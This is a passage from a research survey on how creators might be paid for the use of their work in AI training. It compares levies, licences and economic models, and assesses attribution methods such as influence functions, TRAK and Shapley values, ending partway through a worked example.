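In *Consent and Compensation* (2024), Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun propose combining a levy on AI providers with a way for owners to opt out. The levy would pay the owners of works that providers use without a licence. This would require finding out which works a provider used, but not how much each one mattered.

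The main precedent for these levies is the private copying levy. In many European countries, buyers of phones and blank discs pay a small charge that compensates creators for copies people make at home, which nobody tracks. In 2024, France Digitale, an association of French start-ups, proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with payment for freely accessible content and ordinary licences for the rest.

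Drexl's levy also resembles Norway's version of public lending right, which funds authors collectively instead of paying individuals for loans. Neither scheme has to determine whose work people used.

### Proposals that keep the right to refuse

The French copyright council commissioned a legal report alongside the economic one. In *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) reject compulsory licences for now because many creators already feel dispossessed. They prefer individual licences, with collective management for owners who choose it. To get developers to negotiate, they propose that courts presume a developer used a work when there are serious signs that it did, and let the developer rebut this with evidence.

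Farchy and Blain set out how to calculate the price of such licences. Someone has to decide which revenue counts, what share of it goes to culture, and how creators divide that share. They would charge companies that sell AI products, including those that build on another company's model, because a model generates no revenue until someone uses it.

The rate would depend on what the product is for. Developers would pay the basic rate for a general chatbot that answers insurance questions, more for an app that identifies songs, which can't work without music, and the most for an image generator that replaces illustrators. French music licensing already works this way. A hairdresser who plays background music pays a much smaller percentage of revenue than a nightclub.

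They rejected charging by how developers use the data, because a developer could buy articles at the low rate for initial training and quietly reuse them for specialised training, where they are worth more. A product's purpose is much easier to see from outside. But the boundary between purposes will also cause arguments, because the same chatbot can answer insurance questions and write song lyrics, and its owner would surely prefer to pay the basic rate.

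Farchy and Blain see no role for attribution in general-purpose models, because each dataset usually has so little effect that measuring that effect could cost more than it is worth. They think attribution could help divide payments when a specialised model has a small, well-documented training set.

The European Parliament also favours negotiation. Its resolution of 10 March 2026 called for voluntary collective licences in each sector, full disclosure by AI providers, and a presumption of infringement against providers that don't disclose. The resolution isn't law. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* criticises it for setting a goal without explaining how to reach it.

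The European Commission has since opened a targeted consultation. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to use protected works. Open Future points out that these aims conflict, since a stronger right to refuse makes data harder to get and a weaker one leaves creators unpaid.

| Proposal | What the payer owes | Who receives the money | Must anyone measure influence? |
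|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1–1.5% of revenue | A central fund | No |
| Open Future | A percentage of EU revenue, not yet set | Creators and rightsholders, plus libraries, archives and public media | No |
| India's working paper | Royalties linked to revenue | Registered rightsholders | Not for the bill |
| Drexl | A flat-rate levy | Creators, whether or not developers used their work | No |
| Senftleben | A levy once AI output can replace human work | Authors, through collecting societies | No |
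| Pasquale and Sun | A levy on AI providers | Owners of works used without a licence | No, but someone must identify the works |
| Farchy and Blain | A negotiated share of revenue, by the product's purpose | Owners of licensed catalogues | Only for some specialised models |
| European Parliament | Whatever each sector negotiates | Owners who join the licence | Depends on the licence |

### Whether collective licensing can work for text

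Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag, two American copyright scholars, doubt that the kind of collective licensing used for music would work for language models. Music collecting societies hold databases of songs and their owners, and radio stations and streaming services can report what they play. Nobody has a similar register of everyone who has written a blog post or a forum comment, and a chatbot's answer doesn't identify the training texts that contributed to it.

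ITIF, an American technology think tank, similarly argues in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that no feasible mechanism could identify the owners of everything in a large training set and pay each in proportion to their contribution.

This objection is strong against paying everyone by influence but weaker against a levy, because a tax office can collect 1.5 per cent of revenue without knowing who wrote anything. The difficulty arises when the fund divides the money.

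Farchy and Blain report that training sets contain up to 10 trillion words. If the €300 million fund from the earlier example paid the same amount for every word in a set of that size, a novel of 100,000 words would earn €3 a year. A blog post of 800 words would earn about 2 cents, which is less than it would cost to find the blogger.

A fund could refuse to pay tiny sums, as library lending schemes do, or pay only people who register. If owners claimed only 1 per cent of the words, the novel would earn €300. The bloggers would in effect subsidise the novelists, just as authors who don't register for British public lending right leave more money for those who do. Many people would find this unfair, but it is workable. The fund would also need a way to reject machine-written text, because people would otherwise register millions of machine-written texts.

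A levy scheme could also divide its money by measures such as book sales, library loans and radio plays, rather than by training data. These figures give some indication of which work people value, and collecting societies already gather them. Payments would then depend on popularity, which might have little to do with what a model learned, so a technical manual that a model learned a great deal from could earn nothing.

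Voluntary licences reach fewer people than compulsory ones. A collecting society can license only its members' work, and small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join. A developer that buys a society's licence still lacks permission to use everyone else's work. In 2025 EU governments reported that AI licences from collecting societies were still rare.

#### The loss of the right to refuse

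Many creators want to be able to refuse the use of their work for AI training. European Business Magazine compares Mistral's plan to a compulsory purchase order, under which an owner is paid but cannot refuse to sell. A payment of €3 may not satisfy a novelist who hates the idea of training a machine to write novels.

Open Future replies that the right to refuse brings in money only from developers who agree to a licence, and that the richest ones mostly decline. Creators would give up that right in exchange for a share of every developer's revenue. How good a bargain this is depends on the rate and on whether courts would otherwise force the developers who decline to pay.

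Press and music companies also fear that a single rate would undervalue their most sought-after work. Farchy and Blain recall that France considered and rejected a blanket licence for music and film downloads about twenty years ago. They believe such a licence would have made it difficult for legal services to develop later. But they concede that a market for AI licences is struggling to form, and they don't rule out compulsory payment. A study for the European Parliament (2025) found that statutory licensing would serve consumers best under most assumptions.

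A compulsory licence could also conflict with the Berne Convention, which allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a licence for almost every work counts as a special case. But private copying exceptions also cover huge numbers of works and exist under the same rules, so compliance depends largely on how precisely lawmakers define the permitted use.

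A narrow licence covering only the copies made during training would be easier to defend but less useful, because a developer could still be sued when its model reproduced a song. A Munich court ruled in GEMA v OpenAI that such memorisation can infringe copyright.

### Who would get the money

Payment for a newspaper article can go to the newspaper without reaching the journalist who wrote it. The Auteursbond, a Dutch authors' organisation, has noted that it is unclear whether journalists will receive any of the GPT-NL money. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have raised the same concern about AI licences in general. Senftleben's *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* distinguishes between whether industries clear their rights and whether individual authors are paid. For example, a record label can sign a lucrative deal while its session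 musicians get nothing.

It can be fair for the publisher to keep some of the money. A newspaper pays salaries and legal costs, and a staff journalist has already received a wage for the article. The publisher's case is much weaker when a freelancer sold it one article for €200 before anyone had thought of AI training.

Open Future would guarantee authors and performers a share that they couldn't sign away. Otherwise, a publisher with more bargaining power could write a waiver into every contract. Drexl suggests a further fund for journalism, which citizens would pay into and voters would allocate each year. To qualify, a publisher would have to spend a minimum percentage of its costs on journalists, so one that replaced its staff with AI could lose the money.

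*Remuneration for AI Training* (2026), a chapter in a handbook of media law, likewise argues that payment rules should support good journalism by humans. A levy could do this directly, but a payment per word in the training data would pay the same rate for a year-long investigation as for a rewritten press release.

### Paying for losses instead

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans considers an alternative for large models, whose developers can't realistically negotiate with every copyright owner. Developers could train first and would then compensate owners for any harm the owners could prove. A poet whose sales hadn't changed would get nothing, even if the model had learned a great deal from her poems.

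This would instead give developers a reason to stop their models from producing close substitutes for a work, but no reason to avoid training on it just because it carried a fee. A developer might train on every published cookbook and still stop its model from giving users a particular author's recipes.

It would be difficult to prove how much harm came from the use of one person's work. Suppose an illustrator's income falls from €40,000 to €25,000 after image generators arrive. Some of the €15,000 may be due to a weak economy or a client who retired. Even if AI caused all of it, training on her pictures probably didn't. She would have lost almost the same commissions to a generator trained on everyone's work except hers. If the law compensates only for harm caused by the use of her work, she may get close to nothing, even though illustrators as a group have lost a great deal.

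Group losses may be easier to estimate, though not with much precision. In 2023 the consulting firm of the economist Ernst Fehr calculated what Google should pay Swiss media for showing their content in search results. It started with a market of 1 billion francs and attributed 55 per cent of it to searches related to news. An experiment suggested that 70 per cent of that revenue depended on the media's content, and the firm assigned the media 40 per cent of the result:

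1,000 million × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 154 million francs

If the media's share were 30 per cent instead of 40, the payment would drop to about 116 million. The experiment can't determine the right share, which is a judgement about how to divide a joint product.

Drexl's levy is based on the argument about group losses and doesn't require individual proof. It would pay the illustrator but also a colleague who had lost nothing. Australia's library lending scheme is imprecise in the same way, since no author has to show a lost sale.

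## What economic models predict about developers' choice of data

A developer that pays for training data gains from using a source if the revenue the source adds exceeds the payment it adds. If R is the developer's revenue and B is its total bill, it keeps source i when:

R(with i) − R(without i) > B(with i) − B(without i)

The charging base determines the right-hand side:

| Charging base | Payment that source i adds |
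|---|---|
| Price c per unit of influence | c × w(i)u(i) |
| Fee f per work | f × number of works in i |
| Levy at rate t on revenue | t × revenue that i adds |

As in the pool formula, u(i) is measured influence and w(i) is a weight. Under the levy, the developer keeps a fraction 1 − t of the revenue a source adds, so it never saves money by dropping a source that adds revenue.

### Minority-language books under each rule

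Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year from a model, and the eligible works in its training data have 50 units of influence. A price of €2 million per unit would cost the developer €100 million. A levy of 5 per cent of revenue would cost the same, and a fund would then distribute the money in proportion to influence. Books in a minority language account for 5 of the 50 units and add €12 million to revenue.

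| Rule | Payment the books add | Developer's choice | Authors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | €10m | Keep | €10m |
| Price per unit, double weight | €20m | Drop | €0 |
| 5% levy | €0.6m | Keep | €10m |
| 5% levy, double weight | €0.6m | Keep | €18.2m |

At the ordinary price, the developer makes a €2 million profit from the books and keeps them. If lawmakers double the books' weight to support the language, the books cost €20 million but bring in only €12 million, so the developer drops them. Under the levy, dropping them would lose that €12 million and save only €0.6 million, so the developer keeps them. Doubling the weight then gives the books' authors 10 of 55 weighted units, at other authors' expense. A cultural weight therefore protects works when it affects only how the levy is divided among authors, but can lead developers to exclude them when it raises what developers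 pay.

Lawmakers who prefer a price per unit could still avoid the problem by charging the developer an unweighted price and applying the weights only when the fund divides the money. The developer would then pay €10 million for the books, and their authors would receive €18.2 million.

A fee per work has the same weakness. If the collection contains 8,000 books, the developer keeps it at €1,000 per book, or €8 million in total, but drops it at €2,000 per book, or €16 million. The two rules put different works at risk. A fee makes a slim volume of poetry as expensive as an encyclopedia, so the developer drops works that each add little revenue. A price per unit puts at risk works that have a lot of influence relative to the revenue they bring in. These may include books in a small language, which can strongly affect a model's answers in that language even though few customers pay for those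 answers.

The levy isn't perfectly neutral. If cleaning the books and training on them cost €11.5 million, the developer would make €0.5 million from them without a levy and lose €0.1 million with one. The levy changes the decision only for sources that barely break even. It distorts choices more if cost-free data counts in the denominator, as in the rule that Keating and colleagues study. With 50 units of cost-free influence alongside the 50 eligible units, outside authors get half of the €100 million, and dropping the minority-language books saves the developer €2.9 million rather than €0.6 million. The developer would still keep these books, but it would drop a similar collection that added only €2 million.

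Most actual deals seem to use a simpler charging base. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found that buyers often pay a lump sum. News Corp, for example, settled for roughly $250 million over five years. Only six of the deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those has a public amount, which is $2,500. Once a developer has agreed to a lump sum, one more article costs nothing and dropping an article saves nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. (Since 57 of the 73 deals don't disclose the amount, some may contain charges per use that nobody outside knows about.)

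### Caps and thresholds

If an AI developer owes each author a price per unit of influence, up to a cap like Britain's, it owes nothing more for further influence from an author who has reached the cap.

Suppose payments to each author are capped at €10,000 a year, and a bestselling novelist's books already have enough influence to reach the cap. Adding another of her novels costs the developer nothing, while adding a debut novel with influence worth €500 costs €500. If each would add €300 to revenue, the developer includes the bestselling author's novel and leaves out the debut, which is the opposite of what most people want from a cap.

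If amounts below a minimum are not paid out, developers can use small sources for free. With a minimum of €50 and a price of €2 per unit of influence, a blogger with 24 units would be owed €48 but get nothing. Across a million such bloggers, the developer would save €48 million. A 25th unit would cost the developer €50, because the blogger would then qualify for the whole amount. The developer would therefore rather leave out the post that brings the blogger to the minimum, unless that post adds more than €50 to revenue.

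If the threshold and the cap are used to calculate what a developer owes, the developer can save money only by dropping authors who fall between them. These are probably the people a payment scheme is most intended to support, since they have a real readership but no bestseller. If the two rules are used only to distribute the proceeds of a revenue levy, the developer owes the same total whoever qualifies, so it has no reason to avoid these authors.

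### How easily developers can switch to free data

The revenue a source adds depends on what the developer could use instead. If free books in the same language would bring in €9 million of the €12 million, the minority-language books add only €3 million. At a price of €10 million, the developer would then exclude them even without a double weight. The 5 per cent levy would still give the developer no reason to drop them.

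The supply of free English text is large but limited. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including government documents, old books, research papers and software code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. They were strong on coding and academic knowledge but weaker on everyday common sense. Personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports seem to help with common sense, but few are openly licensed.

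Llama 2 came out in 2023, so this is a modest standard. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both models on most tests. For the longer training run, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to 16 times, which they expect to bring diminishing returns.

A fairer comparison trains identical models on different data. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The last column below averages the nine tests that remain after removing MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA:

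| Training data | All 11 tests | Nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (filtered web pages, mixed or unspecified licences) | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae (permissive text plus much synthetic text) | 56% | 59% |
| Comma (Kandpal and colleagues' free text) | 50% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part (free text) | 47% | 53% |

*MixtureVitae* (2025) argues that developers can now avoid risky copyrighted data without losing performance. The last column, which leaves out two tests, gives reason for doubt. On those two tests, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did little better than guessing, while MixtureVitae includes instructions and reasoning exercises that seem to help with them. On the other nine, the model trained on MixtureVitae trailed the FineWeb-Edu model by five points. However, MixtureVitae rose from eighth of nine datasets at the smallest model size to fourth at the largest, so small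 experiments could underestimate what free data can do for a large model.

Synthetic text creates a loophole in payment by influence. A developer could train one model on eligible novels, have it write millions of stories, and train its next model only on those stories. If the rule counted only the works in each model's own training data, the novelists would earn nothing from the second model. Under a levy on all AI revenue, the developer would owe the same percentage on both models. Kandpal and colleagues left out AI-generated text because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

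#### Dropping individual publishers

A developer can give up some publishers with almost no loss in performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on web text with and without sites that had blocked AI crawlers. Removing those sites cut the text by 8 per cent, and the average score went from 42.5 to 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave a score of 42.6.

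One reason is that other websites republish the news. After the researchers removed sites that had opted out, 0.27 per cent of the remaining documents still shared a run of 50 words or word parts with New York Times articles, down from 0.35 per cent. Under a price per unit, a developer could drop the newspaper and train on the copies. The newspaper would lose its payment even though the model had learned from its reporting.

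Medical publishers are harder to replace. Late in a long training run, Fan and colleagues added medical sites that had opted out, and the model's score on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0. These publishers could charge more than a news site before a developer dropped them. But much of the text that remained in every version was presumably copyrighted too, so the experiments measure the loss of certain publishers rather than of everything a payment scheme might cover.

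#### Smaller languages

Free text is scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. That is almost three times as much as all the Dutch text in GPT-NL, but less than half a per cent of Qwen3's training data. Existing opt-outs also affect languages unequally. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the Swiss model that respects opt-outs, finds that they removed more tokens from the model's English data than from its data in other languages.

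Norway's culture ministry commissioned a direct measurement from the national library, to inform a possible compensation scheme for authors. de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained models with 7 billion parameters with and without copyrighted books and newspapers from Norwegian publishers. They then continued training the model without this material on particular parts of the collection:

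| Material added | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers, from the start | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

A developer that relied on these tests would leave out the novels even if they were free, and would do the same under a levy, which protects only sources that add revenue. However, the tests measure the value of fiction poorly, because they cover skills like translation, summarisation and answering questions but not storytelling. The model trained on extra fiction also produced more varied text.

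When the researchers began with Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English text, the Norwegian material made very little difference. A developer with a strong English model may therefore lose little by refusing to pay Norwegian publishers. But Mistral hasn't disclosed its training data, which de la Rosa and colleagues point out may have included similar material. If so, a developer who used Mistral 7B instead of paying for Norwegian books would still be relying partly on such books.

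After seeing the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which did about as well. So although the publishers' collection as a whole improved the model noticeably, the developer could lose some of the newspaper text with little effect.

Nobody has converted these test scores into revenue, so how much they would affect developers' choices is uncertain. The evidence suggests that a price per unit could easily lead a developer to drop a single news publisher, because the developer loses so little by doing so. Giving up all eligible works to escape a 5 per cent levy is much less attractive. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, that would lower the test score from 57 to 50 per cent, or to 56 with synthetic text, and customers can easily switch to a better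 model.

### The price of overlapping works

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that overlap between works can keep creators' pay too low even if every creator has the right to refuse. In their model, each question has one best answer, and each creator's work is an imperfect estimate of it. A single AI firm buys and combines the estimates. When the creators' errors are correlated, each work partly duplicates the others.

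With n equally precise works and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the precision of the combined estimate, relative to that of one work, is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose there are 100 creators, the correlation is 0.5, and the estimate's value to the firm is proportional to its precision. With all 100 works, the estimate has a relative precision of 1.9802. Removing any one creator's work lowers this to 1.9800. If the firm pays each creator only what it would lose without that creator's work, the 100 payments add up to about 1 per cent of the total value.

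A higher price creates a different problem. If each of the hundred works costs a hundredth of their total value, the firm gains by buying only nine. It still gets 91 per cent of the value, and the other 91 creators get nothing. A price per unit of influence can cause either problem, depending on whether it is based on what the model would lose without each work or on each work's share of the total value. A levy on revenue avoids both because dropping a duplicate saves the firm almost nothing.

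Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that coordinates the creators' decisions and divides the royalties. If the intermediary sold all 100 works together, the firm would have to pay a fair total or get none of them. Farboodi and colleagues describe the analysis behind this proposal as "quite preliminary".

The models also predict an originality penalty, in which AI firms favour representative data and so give creators a reason to produce more of the same. The weakest assumption behind this prediction is that there is a single best answer. This is reasonable for a question about the boiling point of water, where an unusual answer is probably wrong, but it fits poetry poorly, since people often value a poem because nobody else would have written it.

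The assumption of a single buyer matters less. Several AI firms might compete for exclusive access to a distinctive archive, but competition wouldn't help the owner of an article that fifty other websites have republished.

### Whether payment would bring back new work

Payment also affects how much new work there is to train on. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, compares policies by their effect on total welfare, which is the sum of what users, AI firms and creators gain, minus the cost of new works and administration. The value of AI in this model, A, depends on how much of the existing stock of works developers can use and on how fresh that stock is:

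A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of works, and σ is the share available for training. When μ is 1, creators produce enough new works to keep the stock fresh; below 1, the stock ages and AI loses value. The exponents γ and m determine how much missing works and stale works matter, respectively. Under a statutory licence, developers may train on all the works and pay a percentage of revenue into a pool that funds new ones.

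| Policy | Welfare per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | $98.8bn |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6bn |
| Free use | $79.8bn |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | $73.9bn |
| Licensing market on the creators' best terms | $63.6bn |

Peukert presents these figures as illustrations rather than policy advice. The statutory licence does best because it keeps all the existing works available and pays just enough for new ones. It is much better for users than for creators. Creators receive $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of it producing the extra works, leaving a net gain of only $3 million. In the licensing market, they would gain $32.2 billion.

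#### The evidence that creators stop

In the model, free use does badly because creators respond to AI by producing less. Peukert relies on a study of Unsplash, a photography platform that released pictures for commercial AI research. After the release, photographers whose pictures were included uploaded about 21 per cent less than those whose pictures were not.

Three other studies of stock-photo platforms also found declines in contributions. One found that output fell by 21 per cent on a platform that used its contributors' material for training, while output on another platform was stable. A second found about 20 per cent fewer human-made images after a platform began to accept AI-generated ones. Competition from AI, rather than the use of pictures for training, may have caused that decline. The third found fewer contributions on a platform that introduced generative AI and more on a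 competitor that banned it.

That third result suggests that some photographers moved their work elsewhere instead of making less. If so, total output fell by less than the drop on any one platform. The size of the drop matters in the model because, with the value that Peukert chooses for m, welfare under free use is proportional to the flow of new works, so a 21 per cent drop in new works reduces welfare by 21 per cent. If the true drop were 2 per cent, most of the statutory licence's $19 billion advantage over free use would disappear.

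The studies also can't show whether payment would bring the photographers back. Unsplash lets people use its pictures for free, so many of its contributors probably weren't trying to earn a living from them. Someone who left because they disliked AI may not return for a small payment. Peukert cites better evidence that payment can matter. When parts of Italy gained copyright under Napoleon, composers there wrote more and better operas.

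#### Costs, coverage and the royalty rate

Peukert recommends a "modest" royalty, but the results imply a high one. AI firms keep $2.3 billion and creators get $2.2 billion, so about half of the firms' sales goes to creators. Mistral suggested a royalty of 1 to 1.5 per cent.

A royalty that high does little damage in the model because users pay so little for AI compared with what they gain from it. By Peukert's formulas, the royalty would roughly double the price of AI, from about 1 to 2 per cent of what the keenest user would pay, and use would fall by about 1 per cent. These numbers come from an experiment that measured how much money Americans would want to give up AI. But people who would demand a lot to give up AI altogether may still switch to a cheaper model when one company doubles its price. If so, a company that could avoid the royalty, perhaps by using only free data, would take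 many customers from those that paid it.

The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert bases it on an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 dollars. If new works cost ten times that much, the formulas imply that fully restoring output would leave society worse off than free use, because the royalty required would make AI much more expensive. A regulator could still aim for a smaller increase in output.

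Dividing the royalty pool by influence raises the cost further, because some of the money would go to old novels and photographs, whereas in the model it pays for new works. If only a quarter of the money supported new work, the pool would need to be four times as large. For Peukert, the purpose of payment is to encourage future work, so a scheme with that aim might pay only for recent works, or pay more for them.

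The model's penalty for missing works also looks too severe. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, using data on images, which means that AI loses 21 per cent of its value if 8 per cent of works are missing. Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent of their training text and found no drop in average test score. Test scores aren't the same as value to users, but the gap between a 21 per cent loss and no drop is large. With a smaller penalty, opt-outs would do much less harm and a licensing market would come closer to the statutory licence.

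Peukert tests some of these choices and finds that the advantage of the statutory licence shrinks if a few AI firms dominate the market, or if administration or new works are expensive. Peukert also finds that it's safer for a regulator to set the royalty slightly too high than slightly too low, because a shortfall in new works does more damage than a small increase in price.

### How payment changes what creators sell

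Some companies sell human-made pictures alongside images from an AI trained on those pictures. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this situation in which paying for training data can cause creators to lose customers.

Suppose a photographer leaves the platform unless she earns €100 a month. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, she has to earn all of that from sales. The platform needs her pictures to train its AI, so it keeps the price of human-made photos low enough that customers keep buying hers. Once it has to pay her €110 a month from its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human-made photos, and more customers choose AI images.

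Luo and colleagues' model has two creators, one better than the other. When the platform has to share AI revenue, the weaker creator loses all her sales but continues to supply training data. Both creators earn more, and total surplus rises because AI images match customers' tastes more closely. Customers are worse off because they face higher prices for human-made work and the platform charges as much as they are willing to pay for AI images. The payment changes only how the platform treats human-made work, not the quality or price of the AI images.

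This result depends heavily on the model having only two creators. Each can threaten to take away a large part of the training data, so the platform protects their sales when it doesn't pay them. On a platform with a million photographers, one departure would hardly matter, and the platform would have little reason to protect anyone's sales. The result also requires a company that sets the price of human-made work, so it could apply to Shutterstock or Adobe Stock but not to a chatbot developer, which doesn't set the price of novels.

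Luo and colleagues also consider how much effort customers need to get the image they want from the AI. The weaker creator still loses her sales if the effort is moderate, but some customers return to human-made work if it is high. In the main model, the platform gives both creators equal shares of AI revenue. If shares instead depend on how much each creator's work improves the AI, a creator who has lost her sales and whose work contributes little may earn too little from her data to stay, and so lose that income too.

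#### Paying for AI-generated work by mistake

A pool divided by the number of works may attract AI-generated submissions, as *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* warns. The paper models a platform that can't tell human and AI-generated work apart. Each creator can make something by hand at a cost, generate something with AI for free, or do nothing. A work earns less when the platform already has many of the same kind:

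revenue per work = (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α

Here γ is the platform's commission, p is the demand for that kind of work, q is the supply, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and AI doubles the supply of sunset photos, each photo earns 29 per cent less. Without any compensation scheme, most creators switch to AI. The platform fills with whatever AI tends to produce, niche subjects remain scarce, and customers lose interest.

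Under the proposed remedy, the platform pays a bonus that depends on the kind of work and on what the platform already has, and it doesn't need software that detects AI. For example, it could pay extra for photographs of Estonian folk costumes if customers want them and few exist. In the model, someone who uses AI gets a random picture and can't aim for the bonus, whereas a photographer in Estonia can. The bonus therefore encourages more work by hand, which improves the platform's profit and leaves less AI-generated material in future training data.

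The assumption that AI output is random is hard to defend, because anyone can type "Estonian folk costume" into an image generator. The paper allows for customised output but assumes that customising takes real effort. If it takes only a few seconds, people will generate whatever kind of picture earns the most, and the platform will pay the bonus for images it could have generated itself.

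## How well attribution methods measure a work's influence

Paying creators in proportion to influence requires a score for every work. Computing these scores by retraining a model without each work in turn is far too expensive, so most methods proposed for payment estimate them from a model the developer has already trained, usually by comparing gradients.

### Comparing gradients

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The gradient of a song lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's loss on that song would rise if the parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so the loss falls. If the gradients of a training song and a generated song point in a similar direction, training on the first made the second more likely.

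An influence function turns this into a score for a training example z and an output x:

influence of z on x ≈ g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is a gradient, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the training data tightly constrains a parameter, so removing one example would hardly change it.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the output's gradient is (2, 1). Song A's gradient is (3, 0) and song B's is (0, 3). If we ignore the curvature, H, A scores 2 × 3 = 6 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3, so A gets two-thirds of the royalty. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's score drops to 1.5 while B's stays at 3, so B gets two-thirds.

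For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Two cheaper methods, TRAK and LoGra, first compress each gradient into a much shorter list. TRAK's score is:

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × q(z)

φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and q(z) is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. An example that the model already predicts perfectly therefore scores zero. LoGra stays closer to the original formula:

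(P g(x))ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g(z))

LoGra compresses gradients with a matrix P, which it builds from two small matrices for each layer of the model, so the computer never has to construct a full gradient.

The theory behind these attribution methods assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the score estimates. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the scores are good enough to base payments on.

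### A royalty for generated music

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, proposed one of the first royalty schemes built on these methods. It resembles YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in videos and directs revenue to its owners. A music-generation platform would pool its revenue and divide what each generated piece earns among the training pieces, according to their attribution scores. Because the scores add up note by note, the platform can also divide the money when a customer uses only ten seconds of a song.

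In a 2025 revision, the researchers tested the scores against retraining. They removed random sets of training pieces, retrained the model each time, and measured how much less likely the generated music became. They then ranked the sets by this drop and compared the result with the ranking that the scores predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly.

| Method | Piano recordings | Pop songs |
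|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| Matching melodies | – | 0.068 |
| Audio similarity, two versions | – | 0.014 and 0.016 |
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Deng and colleagues seem too optimistic in taking this as confirmation that the royalty is feasible. If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means that LoGra picks the more influential of two sets about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Part of the error may come from the benchmark, because two training runs on the same data can give different models. But an author's royalty would then still depend on chance differences between training runs.

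TRAK's piano result also averages scores from 50 separately trained models. Training that many is feasible for a small piano model but not for a large chatbot. LoGra needed only one model for the pop songs.

#### Influence without resemblance

The last rows of the table but one concern similarity search, which is much simpler. A separate model converts each piece of music into a list of numbers, e, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

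similarity of z and x = e(z) · e(x) / (|e(z)| × |e(x)|)

Melody matching lines up the notes of two tunes and divides the number of matching notes by the tunes' average length. Two 40-note tunes with 30 matching notes score 0.75.

The few most influential training pieces are also similar to the output, but otherwise similarity has little to do with influence. Deng and colleagues found some "hidden influencers", training pieces that sound nothing like the output but have high influence scores. When they retrained the model without these pieces, it assigned the generated music a lower probability than when they removed random pieces instead. A royalty based on resemblance would have paid the composers of the hidden influencers little or nothing.

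Conversely, some pieces that sounded much like the output had strongly negative scores, perhaps because they begin the same way and then diverge. Fifteen students rated pairs of recordings, and their ratings showed the same pattern, so it doesn't come from how the software measures similarity.

#### From scores to money

Even with perfect attribution scores, the platform has to choose a rule for dividing royalties. Deng and colleagues simulated several rules with 500 generated pieces and 28,000 training pieces. The best-paid 1 per cent of training pieces get 59.6 per cent of the money if only the top-scoring piece earns the royalty for each output, but 2.6 per cent if the top 500 share it equally.

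They rightly describe this choice as a way to tune inequality, but an equal distribution can also be a sign that the scores contain little information. A method that picked 500 pieces at random for each output would give the best-paid 1 per cent about 2 per cent of the money, close to what the simulation found.

### The Shapley value

Leaving out one work at a time gives duplicates almost nothing, as with the two overlapping textbooks mentioned earlier. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It imagines adding the sources to the training data one by one, records how much each improves the result when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

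φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

There are n sources, and v is the value of a model trained on a given set of them.

Take two near-identical cookbooks, A and B, and a car manual, C. Either cookbook alone is worth 58, both together are worth 60, and the manual always adds 40.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
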